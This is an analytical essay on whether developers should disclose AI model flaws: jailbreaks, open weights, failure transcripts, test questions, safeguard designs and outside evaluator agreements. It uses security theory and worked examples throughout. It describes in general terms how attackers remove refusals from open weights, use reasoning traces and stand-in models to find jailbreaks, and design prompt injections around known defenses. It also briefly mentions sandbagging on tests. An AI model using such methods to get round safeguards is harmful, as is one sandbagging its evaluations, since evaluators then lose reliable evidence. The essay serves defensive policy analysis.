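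Attackers can get around this by opening many accounts, as the companies that Anthropic accused of copying Claude allegedly did, or by practising on a stand-in model first. A company also can't repair a weakness it doesn't know about, and closing an account doesn't take back an answer the attacker has already received. But some weaknesses do get repaired, as when Cunningham and colleagues designed their newer classifiers to address two kinds of attack that had worked on the older ones.

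Once a model's weights are public, anyone can switch off the classifiers around it, cheaply remove its refusals, and keep using a version that the developer can no longer patch, according to the AI Security Institute. A summary published with Davies's talk describes open-weight models as 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Early research suggests that developers could limit what removing the refusals reveals by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, but the institute says it is still unclear how well this works.

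How much the weights help depends on what the attacker wants. If the goal is to get a model's knowledge of a dangerous subject, an altered copy is as good as the original, so an attacker with the weights doesn't need to search for a jailbreak. But altering a private copy doesn't help an attacker who wants another person's AI agent to leak a file, just as changing one's own copy of KataGo doesn't help against an opponent's. This attacker still has to find an input that works on the deployed system, and can use the weights only to practise finding one.

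How much the weights help an attacker also depends on how well the closed model is protected. The institute's experts broke open-weight models much faster than the best-defended closed models, but only about as fast as closed models from companies with weaker safeguards. Withholding the weights gave those companies a chance to defend their models, but little protection against a skilled attacker.

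## When disclosure helps the defender more than the attacker

A company that withholds a model's weights, or keeps quiet about a jailbreak, relies on secrecy for protection. Computer security researchers have argued for decades about when that works. Their theory concerns ordinary software, where a programmer can usually find and fix the faulty lines, so parts of it may not apply to neural networks.

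### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Modern encryption follows this rule. Peter Swire's *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001) gives the example of RSA, a widely used cipher whose workings are public. An attacker who steals one person's private key still can't read messages to anybody else, and the victim can switch to a new key.

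A neural network has no obvious equivalent of a cipher's key. The weights come closest, since a developer can keep them private while publishing the model's design and training method. But an attacker needs the key to break a good cipher, whereas people have beaten the Go program FineArt without seeing its weights. All users of a model also share the same weights, so a flaw that one attacker finds works against everyone, and the developer can't replace the weights without retraining the model.

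In some games, random choices can serve as a key. A player who picks rock, paper or scissors with equal odds can safely announce this strategy, as long as the next choice stays secret. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, any strategy with zero exploitability meets Kerckhoffs's standard in this way. Randomness gives much less protection to a system that misjudges a whole class of situations, as in the chess matches. A chatbot that varies its answers even helps an attacker who keeps repeating a request.

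Swire suggested giving each user a slightly different copy of a program, so that an attack on one copy might fail on another. Fine-tuned language models provide a rough test of this idea. Tan and colleagues' attack usually worked on private models fine-tuned from a public one, but secretly rearranging the public model's weights before fine-tuning made the attack much less effective.

### Anderson's symmetry argument

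Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, concluded in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that under ideal conditions, openness helps attackers and defenders equally.

Suppose that a program has many bugs and that a random test triggers bug i with probability Eᵢ. If developers remove each bug as soon as a test reveals it, bug i survives t tests with probability of about e^(−Eᵢt). The chance that the next test fails is then about

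E(t) = Σ Eᵢ e^(−Eᵢt) ≈ K/t

where K depends on the quality of the original code. Testing removes the common bugs quickly, but the rare ones remain, so reliability improves slowly. Doubling the average time between failures takes twice as much testing. The approximation holds when the bugs are spread evenly across orders of magnitude, with about as many that appear once in 100 to 1,000 tests as once in 1,000 to 10,000.

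Now suppose that hiding the source code makes every bug λ times harder to find. The defenders' t hours of testing then achieve only as much as t/λ hours with the code, which leaves more bugs behind. But attackers also work λ times more slowly. Their chance of finding a bug in the next hour is

(1/λ) × K/(t/λ) = K/t

so λ cancels out. For example, let K = 1, t = 10,000 hours and λ = 5. With open code, an attacker needs about 10,000 hours to find a bug. With closed code, the defenders' testing is worth 2,000 hours, so an attacker with the code would need 2,000 hours, and one without it needs five times as long, or 10,000 again.

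Secrecy helps if the defenders can see the code and the attackers can't. The attackers' rate then falls to K/(λt), and they need 50,000 hours. Anderson expected this advantage to fade for commercial software, because a few dozen employees test a product with the code and then tens of thousands of outsiders test it without the code. A developer who keeps a model's weights private has the same kind of advantage, but its size depends on λ, which is how much the weights speed up the search. Gradients have so far added little to the search for jailbreaks, so λ may be close to 1 there. It is probably much larger for a Go engine if the developer has a private copy with adjustable search.

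### Where the symmetry breaks

Anderson gave a fuller account in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*. His theorem assumes that a system has enough bugs for statistics to apply, that the bugs are independent, that testers find them at random, and that developers fix each one immediately without bringing old bugs back. He described the theorem as a way to identify which departures from these assumptions matter, and several of them matter a great deal for blind spots.

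Bugs can be related, so finding one can lead to many others. For about 20 years, few people outside the payment industry paid attention to the processors that banks use to protect PINs. Researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, many more soon followed, and the technology became largely ineffective. Similarly, Go players soon found variations of the cyclic attack.

Slow repairs give attackers time to use what they have read. Anderson cites a finding that IBM fixed mainframe bugs the eighth time customers reported them. Customers then often postpone installing a fix because it can stop an important system from working.

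Rare bugs favor the attacker even if everyone searches equally well. Anderson imagines a system with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker needs only one bug, and finding any one takes about 1,000 hours. A defender who tests for a million hours finds about 1,000 bugs, or 0.1% of the total, and so has about a 0.1% chance of having fixed the one that the attacker finds. Fixing those 1,000 bugs increases the time the next attacker needs to only about 1,001 hours.

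Eric Rescorla's *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* found that the available data could not rule out a constant rate of flaw discovery in a given program. A constant rate would mean that years of repairs had made flaws no harder to find. In that case, publishing and fixing one flaw barely protects people who install the patch and exposes everyone who doesn't.

How much disclosure helps a neural network's developer depends on whether the network's flaws are separate or belong to a few classes. If retraining on one jailbreak also blocks a thousand similar ones, publishing it could help the developer far more than Rescorla's argument suggests. But if the network learns to resist only the published example, publication shows attackers where to look for similar jailbreaks that still work. KataGo's partial repair falls somewhere between these cases.

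### Swire's model

In *Response to comments on Security and Obscurity* (2004), Swire described his later work as asking how far Kerckhoffs's assumption generalizes. Cryptographers say that there is no security through obscurity, but armies hide their defenses. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarizes the article in which Swire tried to reconcile these views. He considered separately how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders, which gives four cases.

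| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: facts that anyone can already look up | Open source: code that outsiders can test and improve |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: the location of a hidden trap | Information sharing: warnings that both sides can use |

How well secrecy works against attackers depends on how often they can attack, how much they learn from each attempt, and how easily they share what they learn. Swire's usual example is a pit covered with leaves. It may stop the first intruder, but anyone who sees it collapse will walk around it next time and can tell others to do the same.

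Software is often more like the second visit to the pit, because attackers can learn from earlier attempts. Swire imagines a program with twelve ways in, eleven of which make it freeze permanently. A hacker with a single copy has a one in twelve chance of choosing the right way. A hacker who can make more copies will find it within twelve tries, and in 6.5 on average.

In an exchange in *Security & Obscurity* (2004), security researcher Dave Aitel objected that the hacker wouldn't even need more copies, since anyone can run the same program as many times as necessary. Swire answered that this isn't true of a program on somebody else's system. Likewise, people can attack a downloaded language model without limit, while a company that hosts its model can count attempts and close accounts.

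How much attackers learn is harder to judge. Adam Shostack, another security researcher, warned in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) that defenders who underestimate it will make bad decisions, and Swire agreed that it was often hard to estimate. Researchers can measure it more directly for language models. Kaneko and Baldwin did so by counting the queries that attacks needed with different kinds of access.

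Swire thought disclosure helps defenders most when a system has many users, its owner can't reach friendly users without also reaching attackers, and nobody can order the users to install a fix. An army doesn't have these problems, because it knows who its soldiers are and can give them orders. The owner of a hosted model is closer to the army's position, since it can change the model for everyone without telling anybody why. The developer of a downloadable model can't do this and may have to warn the public.

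Swire also accepted that openness can do harm when defenders have fixed everything they can and a flaw remains. If the flaw is published, more people learn how to exploit it, but the defenders get no help in fixing it. Early in the twentieth century, for example, the best codebreakers in Europe could read other countries' diplomatic messages fairly easily, and diplomats had no fundamentally strong cipher to switch to. A developer is in much the same position when a model's blind spot persists after repeated retraining.

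### Do attackers use published flaws more?

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, counted attacks on 14 honeypots, which are decoy computers with no legitimate users. They tracked 328 software flaws over nine periods of about a week each between November 2002 and December 2003, and attackers used only 44 of the flaws.

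The researchers compared changes in attacks on published flaws with changes in attacks on flaws that were still secret. They estimated that publishing a flaw added 0.74 attacks per computer per day and that patching a published flaw removed 0.48. But these figures contain an error, because attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 to 0.28 per day between two of the periods and the paper's table lists the change as a rise. With the sign corrected, the estimated effect of publication shrinks to about 0.25 and the estimated benefit of patching disappears.

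They also ran a regression that controlled for fixed differences between flaws. It estimated that publication added 0.11 attacks per day and linked patches for published flaws to 0.17 more attacks. When they accounted for the time since publication, however, patches seemed to reduce attacks. The study therefore gives some support to a modest rise in attacks after publication, but its results on patching depend on the method.

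Patches can also help attackers, who can examine them to see what they change. On average, the first attack came 16 days after publication for flaws with a patch and 40 days for flaws without one. Companies choose which flaws to patch first, so the patches may not explain all of the difference.

In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham compared security flaws that were publicly disclosed immediately with flaws that the discoverer first reported privately to software or security companies. Immediate disclosure made attacks start sooner and reach more of the possible targets, especially when many other flaws became public around the same time. The total number of attacks stayed about the same.

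Ransbotham and Mitra write on the LSE's business blog that the data came from 2.4 billion alerts at 960 firms. Attacks on immediately published flaws also ended sooner, which they take as a sign that defenders responded faster. The study compares two ways of disclosing a flaw, so it doesn't show what would have happened without any disclosure.

A study of attacks that began before the public knew about a flaw found a much larger effect. Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitras of the security company Symantec identified 18 such attacks between 2008 and 2011, which had lasted 312 days on average (The Register, 2012). After the flaws became public, the number of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000. That is the extreme case, and attackers had already found all of these flaws useful. Many crude attacks on patched computers may also do less damage than a few on carefully chosen victims.

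### The case for secrecy

Someone who wants to keep a flaw secret usually assumes that attackers don't already know about it and can't easily find it, that outsiders would add little to the defense, and that a repair would be slow or incomplete.

Attacks increase so much after a typical flaw is published that most attackers probably didn't know about it beforehand. But a few people may have been using it for most of a year before then, as the attacks that Bilge and Dumitras found show. KataGo's blind spot fits the argument for secrecy better, because nobody is known to have used it in the engine's first three years. Jailbreaks fit it less well, because attackers can try techniques that are already public, as the AI Security Institute's experts did.

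Publishing a flaw helps attackers more when the flaw is hard to find. Publishing the cyclic attack saved later attackers a long and expensive search, and publishing a universal jailbreak for a well-defended model would do the same. But an automated search can often misdirect an undefended AI agent quickly, so publishing another successful attack on one would save attackers almost no work.

Anderson observed that evaluators paid by a software company are often much worse at finding flaws than the people who attack its product after release. Outsiders who can read the source code can also propose a fix. Nobody can read a neural network's weights and see which numbers to change, but outsiders can still supply examples for retraining, as online Go players did for KataGo. They can also protect themselves. A business that learns that its AI agent obeys instructions hidden in emails can cut off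 the agent's access to the inbox until the developer fixes the problem.

Software and neural networks differ most in how repairs work. A software patch often removes a bug completely but takes a long time to reach every computer. When Anderson was writing, most network attacks used published flaws that already had patches. The developer of a hosted model can update it for everyone at once, but the new training may stop only some forms of the attack. Someone who relies on a downloaded model can face both problems, since the repair may be incomplete and may never reach their copy.

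### When a repair takes a week or a year

In the newsletter Crypto-Gram (2001), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier proposed graphing the danger from a flaw over time. The area under the graph, which he calls the window of exposure, measures the total danger. On this view, whether publishing a flaw does good or harm can depend on how long the repair takes.

Suppose that a researcher finds a flaw that a few attackers are already using, at a rate of s successful attacks per day. If the researcher tells nobody, the developer will notice the attacks after T days and then take R days to repair the flaw. If the researcher publishes it, the developer starts work immediately, but the rate of attack rises to p per day until the repair is ready. The total numbers of successful attacks are

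silence: s × (T + R)

publication: p × R

so publication is better when R is less than sT/(p − s). Let s = 1, p = 10 and T = 300 days, which is close to the average duration that Bilge and Dumitras found. The threshold is then about 33 days. The table also includes a private report to the developer, which leads to s × R attacks if the developer starts work at once and the report doesn't leak.

| Time to repair | Silence | Publication | Private report |
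|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 307 | 70 | 7 |
| 365 days | 665 | 3,650 | 365 |

When the repair takes a week, publication prevents 237 attacks compared with silence. When it takes a year, publication causes almost 3,000 more.

A private report does best in both rows, but only if the developer acts on it. Anderson's team once gave a company nine months' notice of a flaw, and the company spent all of it arguing about which department was to blame. In the example, a developer who ignored a private report for nine months and then took a week to fix the flaw would allow about 280 attacks, four times as many as immediate publication would. A common compromise is to report the flaw privately and set a date for publishing it, which gives the developer time to fix it and a reason not to delay.

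The comparison with silence also assumes that the repair works completely. If it takes a week but stops only 90% of attacks, and attackers who read about the flaw keep trying at the same rate, publication leads to 70 attacks in the first week and one a day after that. The total by day 307 is 370, compared with 307 under silence. The repair would have to stop about 92% of attacks for the two totals to be equal by that date. This threshold would be lower if attackers gave up as their success rate fell, which Ransbotham and Mitra think happens with software. But attackers who can adapt a published attack to the repaired system, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo, have less reason to give up.

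## What publishing transcripts, test results and weights gives away

A developer reporting a model's failures can publish an attack's success rate without the prompts, or share the prompts only with outside researchers who agree to keep them private. These choices help attackers and defenders by different amounts, and some published details stay useful to attackers long after the developer has fixed the fault.

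### Overall scores

An overall score, such as the share of jailbreak attempts that a model resisted, mainly helps an attacker choose a target, since it contains no actual attack. The same model can be much harder to jailbreak on one subject than on another, so an attacker could use separate scores for each subject to decide which requests are worth trying. Attackers can also use a score to estimate how many attempts they will need. If a certain kind of attempt works 2% of the time, it will take about 50 similar attempts on average to get one success.

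Scores let customers compare models only roughly. In the poker competition, programs with nearly equal results differed greatly in exploitability. A jailbreak success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many tries each request got and how often the grader was wrong. A developer can publish those details, along with the attackers' working time and level of access, without revealing any prompts.

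Some critics want much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training taught the model to behave well or only to pass the tests. On this view, a good score is weak evidence until other researchers can examine how the model achieved it.

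### Ordinary transcripts

Ordinary conversations seldom contain rare failures, but an attacker may be able to use the conversations to train a stand-in for the target, as Angell and colleagues did with a model's harmless answers. Since anyone can buy such answers cheaply, a developer gains little security by keeping an archive of them private. Protecting users' privacy is often a better reason to withhold conversations. An archive would help attackers more if the public couldn't query the model, as with a system that a bank uses internally.

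Researchers can learn what people ask for and how often the model makes common mistakes from a small sample of real conversations. If a mistake occurs in 5% of conversations, a random sample of 1,000 will usually give an estimate within 1.4 percentage points of the true rate. The same sample gives an attacker less than 2% of the number of answers that Angell and colleagues used. An archive also becomes less useful to attackers when the model changes.

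Developers protect a model's written reasoning more carefully than its answers. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users a summary instead of the raw reasoning. The company cited user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning. Anthropic displayed the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 but warned that attackers might use it to plan better jailbreaks. Anthropic's next models summarised long reasoning.

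Kaneko and Baldwin's attacks needed far fewer queries when the full reasoning was visible, which supports Anthropic's concern. Companies also have a competitive reason to hide the reasoning, since doing so makes a model harder for rivals to copy, but this protects the company more than its users.

Evaluators can use a model's raw reasoning to notice problems that don't show in its answers. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that several outside groups received direct access to raw reasoning, which helped them look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, received the raw reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post about the results. If developers give users a summary and evaluators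 the full text, they keep much of the benefit, but other researchers can't check how the evaluators interpreted the text.

### Transcripts of failures

People who want to restrict failure transcripts argue that a record of a successful attack is a set of instructions for repeating it. The Go results support this argument, because people learned the cyclic attack without repeating the compute-intensive search that found it. A universal jailbreak could be just as useful to people who would never have found it themselves.

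Defenders need the same records as attackers, which is the case for publishing them. David Wu, for example, needed them to retrain KataGo. Other developers can check their own models for the fault, and customers can stop using a system for tasks where it fails. Readers can also check whether an attack worked, which they can't do from a percentage alone because automatic graders make mistakes.

Many failure transcripts give an attacker little to exploit. If a chatbot invents a legal case in reply to an ordinary question, for example, the error harms the person who asked, and publishing the conversation warns other users.

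Records of attacks can describe the method in general terms and leave out the exact prompt, but how much this helps depends on the attack. In Go, it would have withheld the less dangerous part, because strong players could do more with an explanation of the attack than with the exact moves. Jailbreaks that rely on a story or a character may be similar, since a person who understands why one worked can write another. Leaving out the prompt is more useful for the meaningless strings that gradient attacks produce, because the general idea has been public since 2023 and an attacker would need the string itself.

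Waiting to publish a transcript until after a repair is often safer than editing it. If a company hosts the model and the repair works, the old attack is then of little use against it. But some people keep running old versions of a downloadable model. If, for example, half of the remaining old copies go out of use every 90 days, half are still vulnerable 90 days after the repair, and about 6% are after a year. Waiting also helps less if the repair stops only one form of the attack, since attackers may be able to adapt it, as happened with KataGo.

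Developers mostly publish counts and general descriptions. OpenAI summarizes outside tests in its system cards, the documents that accompany new models, and lets some evaluators publish longer reports after it reviews them. Cunningham and colleagues counted the high-risk attacks that got past Anthropic's classifiers and outlined some of the methods. Such counts show that successes were rare, but not whether a particular success was a fluke or could lead to many similar attacks.

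### Test questions

A published jailbreak test is a collection of attacks that anyone can reuse. Even a test without attacks shows which situations a developer has probably checked, so an attacker can concentrate on the others. But other researchers need the test questions to repeat the test, find errors in it and compare models fairly.

Publication can also ruin a test without any attacker being involved. If the questions enter a model's training data, which researchers call contamination, the model may do well on them without getting any better at new ones. Suppose that a model refuses 70% of harmful requests it has never seen, and that half of the requests in a test appeared in its training data together with refusals. If it refuses all of those, its score is

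0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 70% = 85%

The best evidence that models partly memorise published tests comes from mathematics. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) compared models on a popular public test and on new problems of similar style and difficulty. Accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems. Models that were better at reproducing the old problems tended to drop more, as expected if they had partly memorised them. Many leading models showed little sign of memorisation.

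The evidence is weaker for safety tests. Models now refuse most requests in some older tests, but those requests may just be easy to recognise as harmful. KataGo shows how misleading an old test can become, although it was deliberately retrained against the old attacks. Testing the retrained engine only with those attacks would have suggested that the problem was nearly solved, but new attacks still beat it.

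### Tests that researchers can regenerate

One response to contamination is to replace the test questions regularly. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, describe a way to do this with little human work. They took 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, an existing public test, and ran published attack programs on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to produce a large pool of jailbreak prompts. They counted how many of the four models each prompt worked on and used the counts to choose prompts for a new test.

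They tried the results on ten other models. The table gives the average success rate and the number of pairs of models, out of 45, that each test distinguished, meaning that the 95% confidence intervals for the two models' success rates didn't overlap.

| Test | Average success rate | Pairs told apart | Harmful requests covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 18.4% | 34 | 100% |
| WildJailbreaks, another public test | 63.2% | 39 | 100% |
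| Random prompts from the new pool | 53.1% | 39 | 95% |
| Prompts that worked on the most models | 81.8% | 32 | 77.5% |
| Best prompts for each request | 73.3% | 38 | 100% |

Choosing the strongest prompts raised the success rate by 29 percentage points over choosing at random. But it made the test slightly worse at comparing models, because when nearly every model fails, their scores can't differ as much. Choosing the best prompts for each request produced fewer successes but made it possible to distinguish more of the models.

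If one edition leaks into training data, researchers can make another by running the process again with new attack programs or new models. The new edition might not be a completely fresh test, because a model that has learned to resist one program's style of attack may also resist new prompts in that style.

Regenerating a test is just as useful to attackers. The prompts worked on models that weren't used to build the test, including proprietary ones, so each published edition is also a list of attacks that transfer between models. Attackers can also make a private edition, because the process needs only small open models. Regenerating a test therefore addresses contamination much better than misuse.

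Publishing the method and a sample of prompts while keeping the rest private would reduce both problems. The private prompts can also reveal contamination. If a model resists 95% of 200 public prompts but only 70% of 200 equally difficult private ones, the 25-point gap has a margin of error of about 7 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But private prompts stop being private if the company hosting the model keeps a copy of everything testers send. OpenAI offers some evaluators "zero-data retention" where they need it, which means it doesn't store their queries.

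The same problem affects logs of AI agents at work, which often contain test questions and partial solutions. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents that Princeton researchers run, encrypts the logs it publishes, which keeps them out of training data that companies collect automatically. It also provides a tool to decrypt them, so a person who wants to read the logs still can. A log that contains a dangerous attack would therefore need access restrictions, such as approval for each reader.

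### Descriptions of safeguards

An attacker who knows how a safeguard works can design an attack around it, as Nasr and colleagues found when they gave an automated attacker the documentation for MELON, a defense against prompt injections. Such a description stays useful to attackers for as long as the developer keeps the design, which may be much longer than any single jailbreak works.

Yet the same team needed other researchers' published designs to show that many defenses were much weaker than reported. If the designs had been secret, companies might have kept relying on defenses that didn't work. Secrecy would have protected MELON's users only a little, since the attacker usually succeeded without the documentation.

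A developer can publish what a safeguard is supposed to stop, roughly how it works and how it performed against attackers who knew the design. The exact settings, such as the score at which a classifier blocks a reply, help attackers more than they help most readers. The developer can easily change them if they leak, so they're better suited to secrecy than the design is. Evaluators still need the settings to check that the developer is using the safeguard it tested.

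### Weights

Publishing the weights helps attackers most. They can remove the model's refusals, practise attacks in private and use the model as a stand-in for models derived from it. These benefits last as long as the model remains useful, because the developer can't take back the copies.

Outside researchers gain the most from weights too. Casper and colleagues argue that testers who see only outputs can find inputs on which a model fails but have trouble finding out why, so they can't predict which other inputs will fail. With the weights, testers can study the model's internal activity or fine-tune it to bring out behavior that ordinary prompts don't trigger. With training data and documentation as well, they can look for situations the developer overlooked.

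Experiments support some parts of this argument better than others. Gradients have so far helped little in finding jailbreaks in language models. But attackers who could observe a game-playing target's internal state did better than those who could see only the game, and the documentation for MELON helped attackers without any extra access to the model. An auditor who had to choose might therefore learn more about jailbreaks from a company's records than from gradients.

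Casper and colleagues discuss technical, physical and legal safeguards that would let auditors run the same tests without taking a copy of the model. An auditor could, for example, work on the company's premises or send instructions to software that runs the tests and returns only the results. Casper and colleagues don't conclude that developers should release weights to everyone.

This works less well for researchers who want to repeat a published test later. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, told an October 2026 conference that reproducing a test may require the weights. An update can make the original result impossible to reproduce, so a company could help by keeping old versions available to auditors.

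A developer that plans to publish weights can try the most harmful modifications before release. In 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned its gpt-oss models before releasing them to find out how capable a malicious user could make them in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Few outside groups had the equipment to repeat this, so OpenAI showed outside reviewers its methods and results over several weeks. It changed the final process in response to their comments and published its reasons for rejecting some recommendations. The reviewers could point out weaknesses in the method, but they relied on OpenAI to run the experiments.

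### What outside evaluators may publish

Evaluators who work inside a company can examine evidence that would be risky to publish, then report their conclusions. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this as the reason for Anthropic's agreement with METR. Some of the information behind Anthropic's safety work could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive.

OpenAI followed in November 2026 with agreements covering METR, the research groups Apollo Research and Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes these agreements. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms for Transluce, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a statement of those for Apollo Research in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The table compares these terms with the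 contract terms OpenAI published a year earlier.

| Agreement | What evaluators can see | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and outside testers, 2025 | Models before release, in some cases without safeguards or with raw reasoning | Testers need written approval |
| Anthropic and METR, October 2026 | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions in agreed categories and decides what falls within them |
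| OpenAI and Apollo Research, November 2026 | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable |
| OpenAI and Transluce, November 2026 | A few models with raw reasoning, internal tests and many transcripts | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |

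The newer agreements give evaluators more freedom to publish than the 2025 contracts did. The rule about internal-only models keeps attackers from learning about a flaw that a later public model may share, but the public still won't hear about failures in models that only the company's staff use. Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody other than the company's managers will see them.

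Evaluators can also describe the limits on their work. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI declined and how those refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls similar rights "meta-transparency" and describes them as essential to the pilot.

Such rights matter most when a company removes a lot. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to say so, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

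Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster, so they reveal little about how much evidence a company would have to hide to protect a model from jailbreaks. METR also reported that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second opinion is most useful for evidence of that kind, but outside researchers can't give one without seeing the evidence.

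A reviewer given restricted access can still disagree publicly with a developer. METR read a private version of Anthropic's August report for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in question was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. For its review of the February report, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR read five passages missing from the public version and asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions. Someone who read only the public reports would have had much less basis for questioning Anthropic's judgment.

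Critics say that OpenAI's evaluators don't have enough access to find what the company has missed. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluator groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Von Arx said of employees, "They help you find your blind spots." OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

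Von Arx's objection fits the evidence from Go. KataGo's users went years without finding the cyclic attack, and an evaluator with a copy of the program and no hint of where to look might have done the same. An employee who remembers a strange result could save the evaluator much of that search. Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from employees unless it confirms the finding independently or OpenAI vouches for it, but it can use the information to decide what to test.

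### Reporting flaws before publishing them

People outside these agreements also find flaws. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Shayne Longpre and colleagues (2025) propose that AI companies adopt the software industry's practice of coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher reports a flaw privately and publishes it later. They recommend a standard report form and a "safe harbor", a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow agreed rules. They also want a shared system for passing each report to everyone whose models might have the same flaw.

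Sharing reports widely is especially important for jailbreaks, because an attack on one company's model often works on others. But each additional recipient could leak the report. If each company has an independent 2% chance of leaking a report before the repairs are ready, a report sent to 20 companies has only a 67% chance of staying secret until then. A coordinator could reduce this risk by first telling the companies whose models the researcher has shown to be vulnerable.

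OpenAI has adopted parts of this approach. SecurityBrief describes a public channel for reporting safety and misuse problems, including prompt injections, which traditional bug bounties often don't cover. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's principles for outside assessors also call for time to fix a problem before publication.

It is harder to tell whether a model's flaw has been fixed than whether a software bug has, because training a model to refuse one jailbreak may block only that wording. A researcher could therefore report some variations of the attack to the developer and hold back others to test the repair. If the held-back variations still work, the researcher has a good reason to delay publishing the method. Meanwhile, the researcher can warn users which tasks are unsafe without revealing how to carry out the attack.

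### Comparing the options

The table lists the six kinds of material. Its durations assume the attacker wants to use the information against the model it came from.

| What the developer publishes | What attackers gain | What researchers and users gain | How long attackers benefit | A partial release that keeps much of the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall scores | A choice of target and a rough budget | A rough comparison of models | Until the model changes substantially | Scores with the number of tries, the grader's error rate and the attackers' access |
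| Ordinary transcripts | Answers for training a stand-in | The rates of common mistakes | Less with each update | A small random sample, with raw reasoning for evaluators only |
| Transcripts of failures | A working attack, or the idea behind one | Examples for repairs and a check on grading | Until a repair covers the variations; longer on downloaded copies | Publication after a tested repair |
| Test questions | Reusable attacks and hints about untested situations | Tests that others can repeat and correct | Until the model resists the attacks | A public sample, a private set and regular new editions |
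| Descriptions of safeguards | Help in designing attacks around them | Independent tests of the defense | As long as the design stays in use | The design in outline, with exact settings for evaluators only |
| Weights | Removable refusals and unlimited private practice | The widest range of tests | As long as the model is useful | Supervised access for auditors without a copy to keep |
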